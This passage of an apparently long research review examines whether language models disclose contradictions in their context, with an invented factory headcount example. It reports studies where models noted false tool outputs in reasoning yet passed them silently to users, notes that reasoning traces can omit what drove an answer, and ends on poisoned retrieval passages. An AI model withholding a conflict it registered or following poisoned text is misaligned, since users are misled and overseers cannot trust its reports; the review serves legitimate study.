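All three models in the legal study are from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines, and larger models may write fuller reports or compare reports better. The study used only 11 tasks, and conflicts in the same task share documents and a final report, so the 438 cases for each rule provide less evidence than 438 independent tests would. Every conflict was numerical. The results also depend on a single language model's judgments. When Zhang and colleagues checked some of them, they found three in which the model had credited a comparison near the planted conflict instead of the conflict itself.

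The study gives no false-alarm rate for any of the three rules. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) uses a design that can measure one. It plants 16 contradictions between distant sections of four documents, each too long to fit in one agent's share, and also gives the agents versions without the planted contradictions.

Compulsory delegation also made three changes at once, any of which could have reduced the number of warnings. It forced the lead to use workers, gave each worker different documents, and stopped the lead from reading any. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping the evidence the same and varying only which agents receive it. With the Tarnholt folders, one version would give both headcounts to one worker, and a second would split them between two workers. A third could split them too, but require both workers to report every headcount, even if it looks normal.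 If the lead flagged the conflict in the third version but not in the second, the workers' omissions would have caused the second version's failure. If it missed the conflict in both, the problem would be the lead's comparison.

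## Do models mention a contradiction when nobody asks about it?

The agents in the legal study were looking for problems and still flagged fewer than a quarter of the conflicts. Most people who use a retrieval system just want an answer. Someone who asks how many people worked at Tarnholt in 2024 has no reason to suspect there are two figures, and finds out only if the model mentions it.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that Google results could conflict for as many as 25% of the unambiguous questions they searched.

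### Real contradictions from Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors can tag an article that contradicts itself or another article. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, checked 261 of these tags, confirmed 130, and used those 130 to write 253 test items. Each item has two passages and a question that they answer differently. In one item, the first passage says that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and the second says that two do.

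Other conflicts (36% of the items) take some reasoning to find. For example, one question is how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*. The first passage gives 761. According to the second, 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which leaves 764.

The ordinary prompt asked for a short answer based on the context. A second prompt told the model to examine the context carefully and reflect all of it, "even if the answer contains contradictory information". People graded five models' answers to 48 of the items. They marked an answer as correct only if it gave both versions, made clear that the two conflicted and didn't favour either one.

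| Model | Correct, ordinary prompt | Correct, prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 21% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 10% |

The models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time when they received only one of the two passages, so they had little trouble reading them. The warning helped Llama 3 mostly with conflicts visible on the surface, where its score rose from 13% to 60%. On conflicts that required reasoning, its score rose from 6% to 18%.

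These scores probably understate how often models disclosed a conflict. The graders marked an answer "partially correct" whether it gave only one version or gave both and preferred one. For Tarnholt, "1,284" and "Probably 1,284, though one paragraph has 1,248" would get the same grade. With the ordinary prompt, 81% to 94% of each model's answers were partially correct, and the grade doesn't show how many of them mentioned both versions.

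### Three incompatible answers in one long text

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, measured disclosure more directly. They adapted a common test in which researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and ask the model about it. Their version hid three contradictory sentences in about 5,000 words from Wikipedia. One gave the capital of Xaltruvia as Fyrundell, another as Zequarith and a third as Dralveth. Other versions asked about a treaty or a biological genus. No answer was correct, so the best reply was to report the disagreement.

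The experiment varied several things:

- how often each statement appeared (once, twice or five times)
- the order of the three names
- whether the statements were near the beginning, middle or end of the text, or spread through it
- whether they were next to each other or some distance apart
- whether the surrounding article was on a related subject

The slides by Kurfalı and Östling give a total of 1,764 combinations. The prompt was the text, the question and the word "Answer:", with no instruction about length. They then sorted the replies into three groups:

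| Model | One name | More than one name | Declined or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Average of all ten models | 82.6% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

At most 17% of replies disclosed the conflict, and the true share is probably lower, because that figure includes replies stating that the information was unavailable. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that models "almost always" fail to signal uncertainty. That describes Gemma 2 9B well, but not Llama 3.3 70B, which gave more than one name in nearly a third of its replies.

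Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did much better. In a trial with the first 50 haystacks, they consistently detected the contradiction and typically refused to commit to one answer. Kurfalı and Östling didn't test them further, partly because the results were so consistent and partly to save money. Fifty haystacks are a small sample, and the first 50 may not be typical of the rest. Still, the averages come mostly from small models and exclude the two models that disclosed the contradiction most often.

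Models that mentioned the conflict didn't always resolve it the same way. Qwen2.5-32B pointed out the disagreement in two arrangements of the same document, but its answer followed the latest statement in one and the most repeated statement in the other.

### Does a short answer rule out disclosure?

Perhaps these models gave a single answer because the prompts seemed to call for one. Hou and colleagues asked for a short answer, although they allowed 250 tokens. Kurfalı and Östling set no limit, but their prompt ended in "Answer:", which still suggests a brief reply.

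Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this objection. They put two conflicting names into 1,000 to 25,000 words of real news articles. For example, one article might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band, Cinderfax, and another might name John Ashwren. Other questions were about a newspaper's editor, a company's chief executive or an organisation's chairman.

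In the main experiment, the researchers told 12 models to answer with only the full name, and almost none of the replies contained both names. They then repeated part of the experiment without that instruction. The table shows how many of 3,000 replies gave both names. The figures with the instruction are sums of the published results for texts in one language and texts in two.

| Model | Length of text | With "only the full name" | Without it |
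|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 (37%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 1,000 words | 1 | 367 (12%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 25,000 words | 0 | 12 (0.4%) |

The objection is therefore partly right. One sentence in the prompt suppressed nearly all of GPT-5.2's disclosures, so the results with that sentence are weak evidence of what the model would do in an open conversation. But GPT-5.2 gave only one name in 63% of its replies when it was free to give both, even though the text was short.

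Length also mattered. Without the instruction, GPT-5-nano's disclosure rate was about 30 times as high for short texts as for long ones. Östling and Kurfalı didn't test GPT-5.2 on long texts without the instruction, so it isn't clear whether a stronger model's rate would drop as much.

They counted a reply as disclosing the conflict if it contained both names, and found no exceptions when they inspected replies by hand. Some of the pairs may not strictly conflict, since a newspaper can have two editors and one chief executive can succeed another. Even then, a reply with only one name would leave the user unaware of the other person.

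GPT-5.2 disclosed less than the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the tests differed in several ways. The earlier test had three conflicting statements, some repeated, each a bare claim about an invented place in an article about something else. The news articles mention each name once, in passing, as when a singer comments on an album cover. Östling and Kurfalı also kept the models' reasoning at its lowest setting, and caution that their findings may not hold for the best models at full effort.

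### Which version does a silent model choose?

When a model gives only one version, its choice can depend on factors that have little to do with which version is true. Repetition had the most consistent effect in the Xaltruvia experiment. Kurfalı and Östling report this effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which a change multiplies the odds that a model will choose a statement. If the three statements each started with a 33% chance, the published odds ratios for the baseline arrangement imply that repeating one statement five times instead of showing it once would raise its chance to 54% in Llama 3.3 70B and 97% in Llama 3.1 8B.

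Those figures come from the probabilities that the models assigned to each name. In the replies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote, repetition had a much larger effect, equivalent to a rise from 33% to 99%. Repetition also raised a statement's chances when the researchers used real countries instead of Xaltruvia.

Repetition can be reasonable evidence if the sources are independent, which five paraphrases of one press release are not. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested both kinds of repetition on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model received documents that opposed its initial answer. Different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%.

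Paraphrases eventually changed more answers than different documents did, but more of them were needed. When an answer changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 different documents. The models could only answer yes or no, so the experiment shows which side they chose but not whether they would have mentioned the other.

Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition could lead models to favor claims from unknown or unreliable sources over claims from highly credible ones. Changing the prompt didn't fix this, but further training reduced it.

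The effect of order is less clear. *Conflicting Needles* lists a bias towards recent statements (those later in the text) in its abstract, but rejects a general effect of this kind in its discussion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the direction of the effect depended on where the statements were placed. When all three statements were together at the beginning of the text, the odds of choosing the third were about an eighth of the odds of choosing the first. When they were spaced out near the end, the odds of choosing the third were about 14 times as high as for the first. Being close to the question seems to have mattered more than coming last. Naphade, by contrast, found that models favoured the evidence they saw first.

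Models were even biased towards some invented names over others. On questions about the capital, Llama 3.1 8B was strongly biased against "Zequarith", while Qwen2.5-3B was slightly biased towards it. Nobody has tested whether models have similar biases between numbers like 1,284 and 1,248.

Language can also affect which name a model chooses. In most of their texts, Östling and Kurfalı gave the two names in different languages, chosen from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. They then swapped the languages and asked again. If a model chose Delcroft when his name was in an English article and Ashwren when the languages were swapped, it had chosen the name in the English article both times.

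The clearest pattern was a bias against Russian. At 25,000 words, GPT-5-mini followed English over Russian in 93 comparisons and Russian over English in 4. The models could find names in texts that were entirely in Russian, so poor Russian skills don't explain the bias. Chinese had an advantage in the longest texts, and many models favoured whichever language the question was in.

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that something other than language decides at least 90% of cases, because they take 1,200 as the maximum number of comparisons per language pair. But by their description of the design, 1,200 is the total for all ten pairs, so each pair has only 120. For GPT-5-mini, the choice between English and Russian therefore followed the language in 97 of 120 comparisons, or 81%. Some of these may be chance, since an arbitrary change in the text can also change the answer, but chance would not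 produce the observed split of 93 for English and 4 for Russian.

### Answers based on real web searches

Experiments with invented bands and countries are easy to control, but real search results conflict in messier ways. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) collects 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Annotators decided whether the results conflicted and, if so, why. The paper also specifies how a model should respond to each type of conflict.

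Models wrote their answers in ordinary sentences, with citations, so a restrictive format can't explain why they didn't mention contradictions. Another language model judged whether each answer met the specification, and it agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100 answers.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. In the last column, the model first predicted the type of conflict and then wrote its answer with that prediction in the prompt.

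| Type | Questions | Expected answer | Met, ordinary prompt | Met, type identified first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer, with no alternatives | 78% | 75% |
| Compatible answers to different readings of the question | 115 | Combine them, without presenting a debate | 83% | 83% |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36% | 73% |
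| Outdated information | 62 | The current answer; older ones are optional | 74% (with misinformation) | 76% (with misinformation) |
| Misinformation | 5 | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source | see above | see above |

With the ordinary prompt, the model did worst on the only type of question where the answer had to show a disagreement. The 36% may understate how often it mentioned both sides, because an answer could do so and still fail by leaning heavily towards one. These questions are also about disputes, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, and models may treat two conflicting headcounts differently.

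Having the model identify the type of conflict first doubled the score on these questions. Across the models tested, this method raised the share of suitable answers by 9 percentage points on average, while supplying the correct type raised it by 24. So models can often write a suitable answer when they are given the type, but the best of them identified it correctly only 65% of the time.

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models can lay out a disagreement. Its dataset, ConfRAG, has 1,814 questions, each with about ten web documents averaging 2,000 words. The documents contradict each other for 57.2% of the questions, but this rate isn't representative because the researchers selected questions likely to be controversial.

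One question is whether people with a cold should avoid dairy products. The model has to sort the documents into groups that give the same answer, and state each group's answer and reasons. Yuan and colleagues score this as three tasks, each from 0 to 1:

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group the documents by answer | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Include every answer | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
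| Include the reasons for each answer | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

These results don't measure unprompted disclosure, because asking a model to group documents by answer already suggests that there may be several answers. They do show that models can leave out part of a disagreement even when the task requires them to describe it. The scores are low partly because the scoring software looks for particular keywords and can miss a correct paraphrase, which may be why people also did poorly. On the second task, GPT-4.1 came fairly close to the human score.

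### When silence is the right response

A model that mentioned every difference between its sources would be tiresome to use and sometimes misleading. Cattan and colleagues don't count "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" as a conflict over when the *Titanic* set sail, because the second is just more precise. An answer that presented them as conflicting dates would wrongly suggest that the sources disagree.

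Outdated information is a similar case. One question is how many people have been on the International Space Station. One source gives 279 as of March 2024, and another gives 258 as of May 2022. Both can be right, but the user wants the newer figure, so the expected answer is 279, with or without a mention of the older number. An answer fails if it presents the two figures as a disagreement between sources.

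The case for silence is weaker when the contradiction comes from misinformation, because the model has to know which source is wrong. It can sometimes work this out. For the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, one source gives a release date of 30 May 2017. Another says the season premiered on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so the first source has apparently confused the two dates. But if a model takes the correct source to be false and leaves it out, the user can't see the mistake. The dataset has only five questions involving misinformation, too few to show how often this happens.

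Encouraging models to disclose conflicts can also make them hedge more. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on questions without a conflict fell from 78% to 75% when it identified the type of conflict before answering, and to 71% when it did both in a single step. Cattan and colleagues examined 40 of the model's unsuitable answers and found that it often expressed needless uncertainty or listed several possible answers when there was no conflict or one source was merely outdated.

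Both Tarnholt headcounts are for 2024, so neither is outdated, and the model can't tell which is wrong. Its answer should therefore include both.

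## When a model says nothing, has it failed to notice?

Suppose a user asks how many people worked at Tarnholt in 2024, and the model answers "1,284" without mentioning that its context also gives the figure as 1,248. The user can't tell from this answer why the model left out the conflict. The model may never have detected it, because no part of its processing compared the two headcounts. It may have detected the conflict but lost that information before answering. Or it may have treated the conflict as unimportant, for example because 1,248 looked like a typing error.

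Telling these cases apart takes other evidence. The table shows what each one predicts.

| Evidence | Not registered | Registered and dropped | Judged unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate question about whether the paragraphs conflict | Yes or no | Usually yes | Yes, or "not in a way that matters" |
| Reasoning written before the answer | No mention | Mentions the conflict | Mentions it and gives a reason to ignore it |
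| Internal signal of conflict | Absent | Present | Present |
| Telling the model that exact figures matter | Little change, unless it prompts a comparison | Little change | The model reports both figures |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. For instance, a model may answer "yes" to the separate question only because the question made it compare the paragraphs for the first time.

### Solving a tax case and checking it

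Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six models the same contradictory texts with two tasks. They started from 91 short cases about US federal income tax. Each case describes a household's income, marriage and children, and asks how much tax somebody owes. They added contradictory sentences to 59 of the cases, which produced 108 versions. Of these, 49 were about whether someone was married, 38 about how a couple filed their taxes and 21 about dependants.

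In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and the couple filed separately. Alice owed $6,621. The contradictory version also contains the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017."

In the solving task, the model received the relevant law, the case and the question. It had to return a single number, or an empty value (null) if the facts didn't determine the answer. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 for both the original case and the contradictory version. When the researchers removed Alice's income instead, it returned null, so it could abstain when a case was defective.

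For the verifying task, GPT-5 mini received the same text in a separate call. It only had to label the facts as sufficient and consistent, incomplete, or contradictory, with no calculation. It chose "contradiction" and explained that the facts had the couple filing both jointly and separately.

The table gives averages over three runs. "Clean" cases are the originals. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the correct tax.

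| Model | Clean cases solved | Contradictory cases given the clean answer | Contradictions flagged when verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 7.4% | 77.2% |

The four most accurate models gave the clean answer in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, but flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when verifying. They both gave the clean answer and failed to flag the contradiction in 11% to 15% of the contradictory cases. The models could therefore detect roughly four fifths of the contradictions in cases where they had given the clean answer.

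The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are harder to interpret. In this set-up, both models answered without reasoning step by step, and they got most of the clean cases wrong. Claude abstained on 43% of the contradictory cases, but also on 16.5% of the clean ones, so some of its abstentions probably had nothing to do with the contradiction.

### What the tax experiment can't distinguish

The results show that the model was able to detect the contradiction in most of the cases where it answered silently. They don't show whether it noticed the contradiction while solving. Verifying requires the model to compare the facts, which it may never do when solving. Sadowski and Chudziak didn't record the models' reasoning, but they suggest doing so as a way to find out whether the solver detects the contradiction internally.

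The answer format let a model abstain but not give a conditional answer, such as "$6,621 if they file separately". If a model noticed both statements and chose the likelier one, its answer would look the same as if it had noticed nothing. That choice may sometimes have been sensible, because other details could have supported the original fact.

The researchers suggest that models abstained more readily when a fact was missing because the calculation couldn't continue. Without Alice's income, one step has no input, but a model given two filing statuses can still complete every step. This explanation fits both a model that never registers the conflict and one that registers it and picks a side.

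When the most accurate models repeated the solving task, their three answers disagreed for only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. A model undecided between two filing statuses might give different answers on different runs, so this is evidence that the models weren't undecided. The evidence is weak, because four of the six models ran at temperature 0, which suppresses random variation.

Some apparent misses in the verifying task were probably correct judgements. The four most accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts about filing status and 78% to 83% of those about marriage, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. A typical conflict about dependants pairs "has a child" with "no dependents". Both can be true, because US law counts a child as a dependant only if the child meets tests such as age and financial support.

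Every contradiction in the study was about a category, such as married or unmarried. The researchers avoided conflicting numbers because readers could take them as an update or an approximation. A model asked to verify the Tarnholt paragraphs might read the conflicting headcounts that way and find no contradiction, so the detection rates above may not apply to headcounts. The missing facts were all numerical, which also weakens the comparison between missing and contradictory facts, because models may treat categories and numbers differently in either case.

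### An extra call that makes the system abstain

A system can use the verifier's answer regardless of what happens inside the solver. Sadowski and Chudziak tested a "contradiction gate" that sends each case to the same model twice, once to solve and once to verify. If the verifier reports a contradiction, the gate replaces the solver's number with null. Otherwise, it keeps the solver's answer.

| Model | Abstains on contradictions, no gate | Abstains on contradictions, with gate | Clean accuracy lost |
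|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0 |

The gate loses accuracy when the verifier wrongly reports a contradiction in a clean case that the solver got right. GPT-5 mini did this most often, wrongly flagging 5.5% of clean cases. Claude wrongly flagged 4.4% but lost no accuracy, because its answers to those cases were already wrong.

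The gate ignores the verifier's "missing" label. Acting on it would reject most valid cases, since the models applied it to 80% of the clean cases on average. They did so because the descriptions leave out details that a strict reader might want, such as a taxpayer's age. The verifier also applied the label to 16% of the contradictory cases. Because it could choose only one label, it may have noticed the contradiction in some of these cases too.

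The solver and the verifier are the same model, so they may miss the same contradictions. The user also learns only that something is wrong from a null. For Tarnholt, a more useful system would show the user the verifier's explanation, with both headcounts.

### Conflicts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Users often don't see this trace. When it mentions a conflict that the answer leaves out, the model must have registered the conflict in some form.

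*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found many such cases. The researchers gave 14 models tools and secretly altered the tools' outputs. In the search test, the models answered 418 factual questions using web results rewritten to support a false answer. For example, the results might name the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one. In the calculator test, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided each result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign of half of them.

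On average, models gave the false answer in 68% of the search runs and 36% of the calculator runs. Even on questions they answered correctly without the tool, they gave the false answer 56% of the time with search and 34% with the calculator. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave the false answer about half the time in a smaller version of the search test.

Across both tests, including runs with less plausible false values, models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that used a false value. Most of these warnings came from Meta's Muse Glimmer, which warned in 53% of its search answers that used a false value. Among the other models, the overall rate was 1.5%.

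For six models, the researchers compared the reasoning with the answer in runs where the model gave the plausible false value. The percentages cover only runs with readable reasoning. In the search test, the figures were:

| Model | Runs with readable reasoning | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning gives the correct answer | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 731 of 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
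| Qwen3-235B | 670 of 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 445 of 821 | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 418 of 639 | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43 of 519 | 62.8% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 116 of 387 | 18.1% | 19.0% | 0% |

In the calculator test, the gap was even wider for the Qwen models:

| Model | Runs with readable reasoning | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning gives the correct answer | Answer warns the user |
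|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 355 of 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 173 of 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 499 of 544 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 368 of 439 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 214 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5 of 75 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Qwen3-30B gave the calculator's false result in 355 runs, and none of its answers included a warning to the user. Its reasoning mentioned a problem in 312 of those runs and contained the correct result in 259, so a failure to notice can't explain why most of the answers lacked a warning.

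The differences between companies' models are much less certain. The Qwen models show their full reasoning, while the GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries, and often omit even those. GPT-5.4-mini may therefore have noticed far more conflicts than appear in its summaries.

The figures also count any remark that a tool's output looked wrong, including remarks about rounding or formatting. A language model did the counting, and people who checked a sample of the Qwen search traces agreed with about 84% of its decisions that a trace mentioned a conflict.

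Calculator use also provides evidence, outside the traces, that models registered conflicts. Nearly every model ran the calculator more often when its results were false than when they were correct, which suggests that something about the results prompted a second attempt. Rerunning the same code gave the same false result, so a model could then have concluded that its own arithmetic was wrong. That would be closer to a mistaken judgement than to forgetting the conflict.

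Models also seem to give a tool's output special weight. In a comparison of six models, they repeated the false result 40% of the time when it came from the calculator, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two versions differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to a tool, but the models could evidently reject most of these results in some circumstances.

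In all these runs, the conflict was between a tool's output and what the model knew or could work out. Qwen3-30B could check a sum by redoing it, but no model can calculate Tarnholt's headcount. The study therefore shows that models can write about a conflict and then leave it out of their answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens when two passages conflict.

### Does silence mean the model thought it didn't matter?

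Luo and colleagues also compared reasoning with answers, using documents that contradicted what the models had learned. In one part, a model read a false document, answered a multiple-choice question and justified its choice in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in its justifications. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often of the five models.

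This affects how to read the paper's category of silent adoption, in which a model follows the false document without comment. The paper says the model never registered the conflict in these cases, but it identifies them from the justification alone. Gemini and the two open models probably mentioned the conflict in their reasoning in some of these cases.

The second part of the study helps test whether models don't mention conflicts because the conflicts seem unimportant. Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic requests with different stakes. One document recommends the wrong emergency procedure for a patient with a stab wound to the chest. In the low-stakes version, the user wants help with personal study notes on such injuries. In the high-stakes version, the user wants to update an emergency department's protocol.

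Overall, models flagged about as many conflicts in high-stakes requests as in lower-stakes ones. If they were leaving out conflicts that seemed unimportant, they should have flagged more when the stakes were high. This counts against deliberate omission as the main explanation, at least for documents that contradict a model's knowledge. The result is less informative about Tarnholt, where the importance of a 36-person difference depends on why the user is asking.

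Plausibility had a much larger effect. Models flagged nearly all documents whose claims they rated as impossible, but only about 25% of those whose claims they rated as agreeing with established knowledge. They may not have noticed the more plausible errors, or they may have considered and accepted them.

In the tax cases, models found more contradictions when asked to look for them. In some other cases, the opposite happened, and a model raised a conflict when asked to use a document that it rated as fully plausible when asked directly. A "no" to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model wouldn't notice the conflict while working.

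### Why a trace is an incomplete record

Much of what happens in a model's layers never appears in its reasoning trace. Luo and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and two later studies in which traces left out information that had critically influenced the answer.

Claude Sonnet 5's results could be an example. In its justification, it often mentioned a conflict that did not appear in its reasoning trace. Perhaps the conflict was already affecting its processing while it reasoned, or perhaps Claude noticed it only when it had to justify its choice. In either case, a reader who saw only the trace would have wrongly concluded that the model would not mention the conflict.

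The explanation in a trace can also be misleading. If a trace contains the sentence "1,248 is probably a typing error, so I will use 1,284", the model might have chosen 1,284 for that reason. Or it might have chosen 1,284 because it came first, and then produced a plausible reason for ignoring the other number. One way to check is to delete or alter the sentence, let the model continue from the edited trace and see whether the answer changes.

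A trace that mentions the conflict is good evidence that the model noticed it, even if the stated reason for ignoring it is doubtful. If a trace doesn't mention the conflict, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice it, and a summary that doesn't mention it is even weaker evidence.

### Looking for a signal inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers produce while processing a text. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for conflicts between passages, the kind in the Tarnholt paragraphs. Its dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 sets of passages. Some contain false information or facts from different dates, some describe different people with the same name, and others express opposing opinions.

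The researchers made a consistent version of each conflicting set of passages, mostly by removing the passages that caused the conflict. They ran both versions through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe at each layer to tell the conflicting sets from the consistent ones. For most types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 (guessing gives 0.5) in the middle or later layers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave similar results.

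The signal depended on how openly the passages disagreed. Probes did well when passages directly supported or opposed the same claim. They did little better than chance on news articles that described the same event with different political slants, where a reader must infer the disagreement from what each article emphasises. The factory paragraphs disagree openly, so they are more like the cases where the probes did well.

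But a probe could also score well by detecting the amount of text, without detecting any disagreement. Conflicts between dates had only 2.3 passages on average, so removing the conflict to make a consistent version would often leave just one. Signals appeared in the earliest layers for conflicts between dates and for people with the same name, and both types had few passages to begin with.

The news articles are some evidence against this explanation. Their consistent versions had also lost passages, yet the probes could barely distinguish them from the originals. But articles vary in length, so the amount of text could have been a poor clue there.

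The experiment with invented factories would allow a cleaner test. Its compatible pairs have as many words as its contradictory ones, so the probe couldn't use length to tell them apart. Some compatible pairs contain two different numbers, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the numbers differ.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the signal. A linear probe, the kind in the ContextConflict study, calculates a score from a hidden state *h*:

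score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training sets the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* so that conflicting texts score high and consistent texts score low. The model's later layers have their own weights and may not use the pattern the probe detects. A more complex probe carries an extra risk, because it can compare the two facts itself even if the model never does.

In Llama 3.1 8B, conflicts between dates were among the easiest for the probes to detect, but the model answered only 19.5% of the questions about them correctly. The signal the probes detected was therefore not enough to produce good answers. This score measures whether the model chose the right side, not whether it disclosed the conflict.

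Yang, Song and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of three models to tell correct calculator results from false ones. They recorded the hidden states just after the model received the result.

| Model | Probe AUROC | How often the model gave the false result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (without reasoning) | 0.997 | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.993 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.000 | 20% |

The probes separated correct and false results almost perfectly in all three models. Two of the models still gave the false result more than half the time, while Gemma gave it a fifth of the time. The strength of the signal can't explain this difference, so it must depend on how each model uses the information or on what else the probes were detecting.

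To test whether the signal affects the model's answer, Yang, Song and colleagues changed the signal using activation steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states after false calculator results and after correct ones, then added a multiple of this difference to the hidden states as the model generated its answer. If the model uses the signal, strengthening it should make the model reject the calculator's results more often.

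Steering generally reduced the number of false results that models passed on. With weak steering, Qwen3-30B gave fewer false results and more correct ones, and it did no worse when the calculator was right. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma also gave fewer false results, but without a similar increase in correct answers. The strongest steering made all three models less accurate even when the calculator was right.

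These results suggest that the signal, or something closely related to it, can affect what a model does. But artificially increasing the signal doesn't show what the model does with it at its normal strength, and a large increase can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to conflict.

The ContextConflict study also used steering, but for a different purpose. The models it tested tended to rely too much on the first passage, so Yang, Liu and colleagues steered the hidden states towards using all the passages more evenly. Llama's accuracy on conflicts between dates rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. This is evidence that the order of passages affects the answer, but it is little evidence about whether the model uses the conflict signal.

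Removing the signal would be a more direct test. Researchers could take a model that normally reports both Tarnholt headcounts and erase the direction in its hidden states that the probe relies on. If the model then reported only one headcount, and erasing a random direction made no difference, the model was probably using the signal. The same test on a model that already answers only "1,284" wouldn't show whether it uses the signal, because it already leaves out the other headcount. For that model, researchers would have to strengthen the signal and see whether 1,248 appears in the answer.

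## Can a model's own judgement reveal corrupted or poisoned passages?

Suppose Tarnholt had 1,248 employees, as its payroll records correctly show, but somebody changed the number to 1,284 on one web page. A contradiction can expose the false number only if the model also has the true one, in another passage or in its memory. If the search returns only the altered page and the model doesn't remember the true number, even a perfect contradiction detector would miss the error.

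If the search returns both pages, the contradiction shows that at least one number is false, but not which one. It also doesn't show that anybody tampered with the text, because many contradictions are ordinary mistakes, presumably including most of those in Wikipedia.

| What the model has | Conflict to find? | What the conflict shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only a passage with 1,284 | No | Nothing |
| One passage with 1,284 and one with 1,248 | Yes | At least one number is wrong |
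| Three passages with 1,284 and one with 1,248 | Yes | At least one number is wrong, but most passages support the false one |
| A passage with 1,284, and 1,248 in memory | Yes | The passage or the memory is wrong |

*EcoSafeRAG* (2025) argues against defences that trust a model's own knowledge over retrieved passages, because people use retrieval to supply and correct that knowledge. Under such a defence, a model that remembered last year's headcount would reject a correct new figure.

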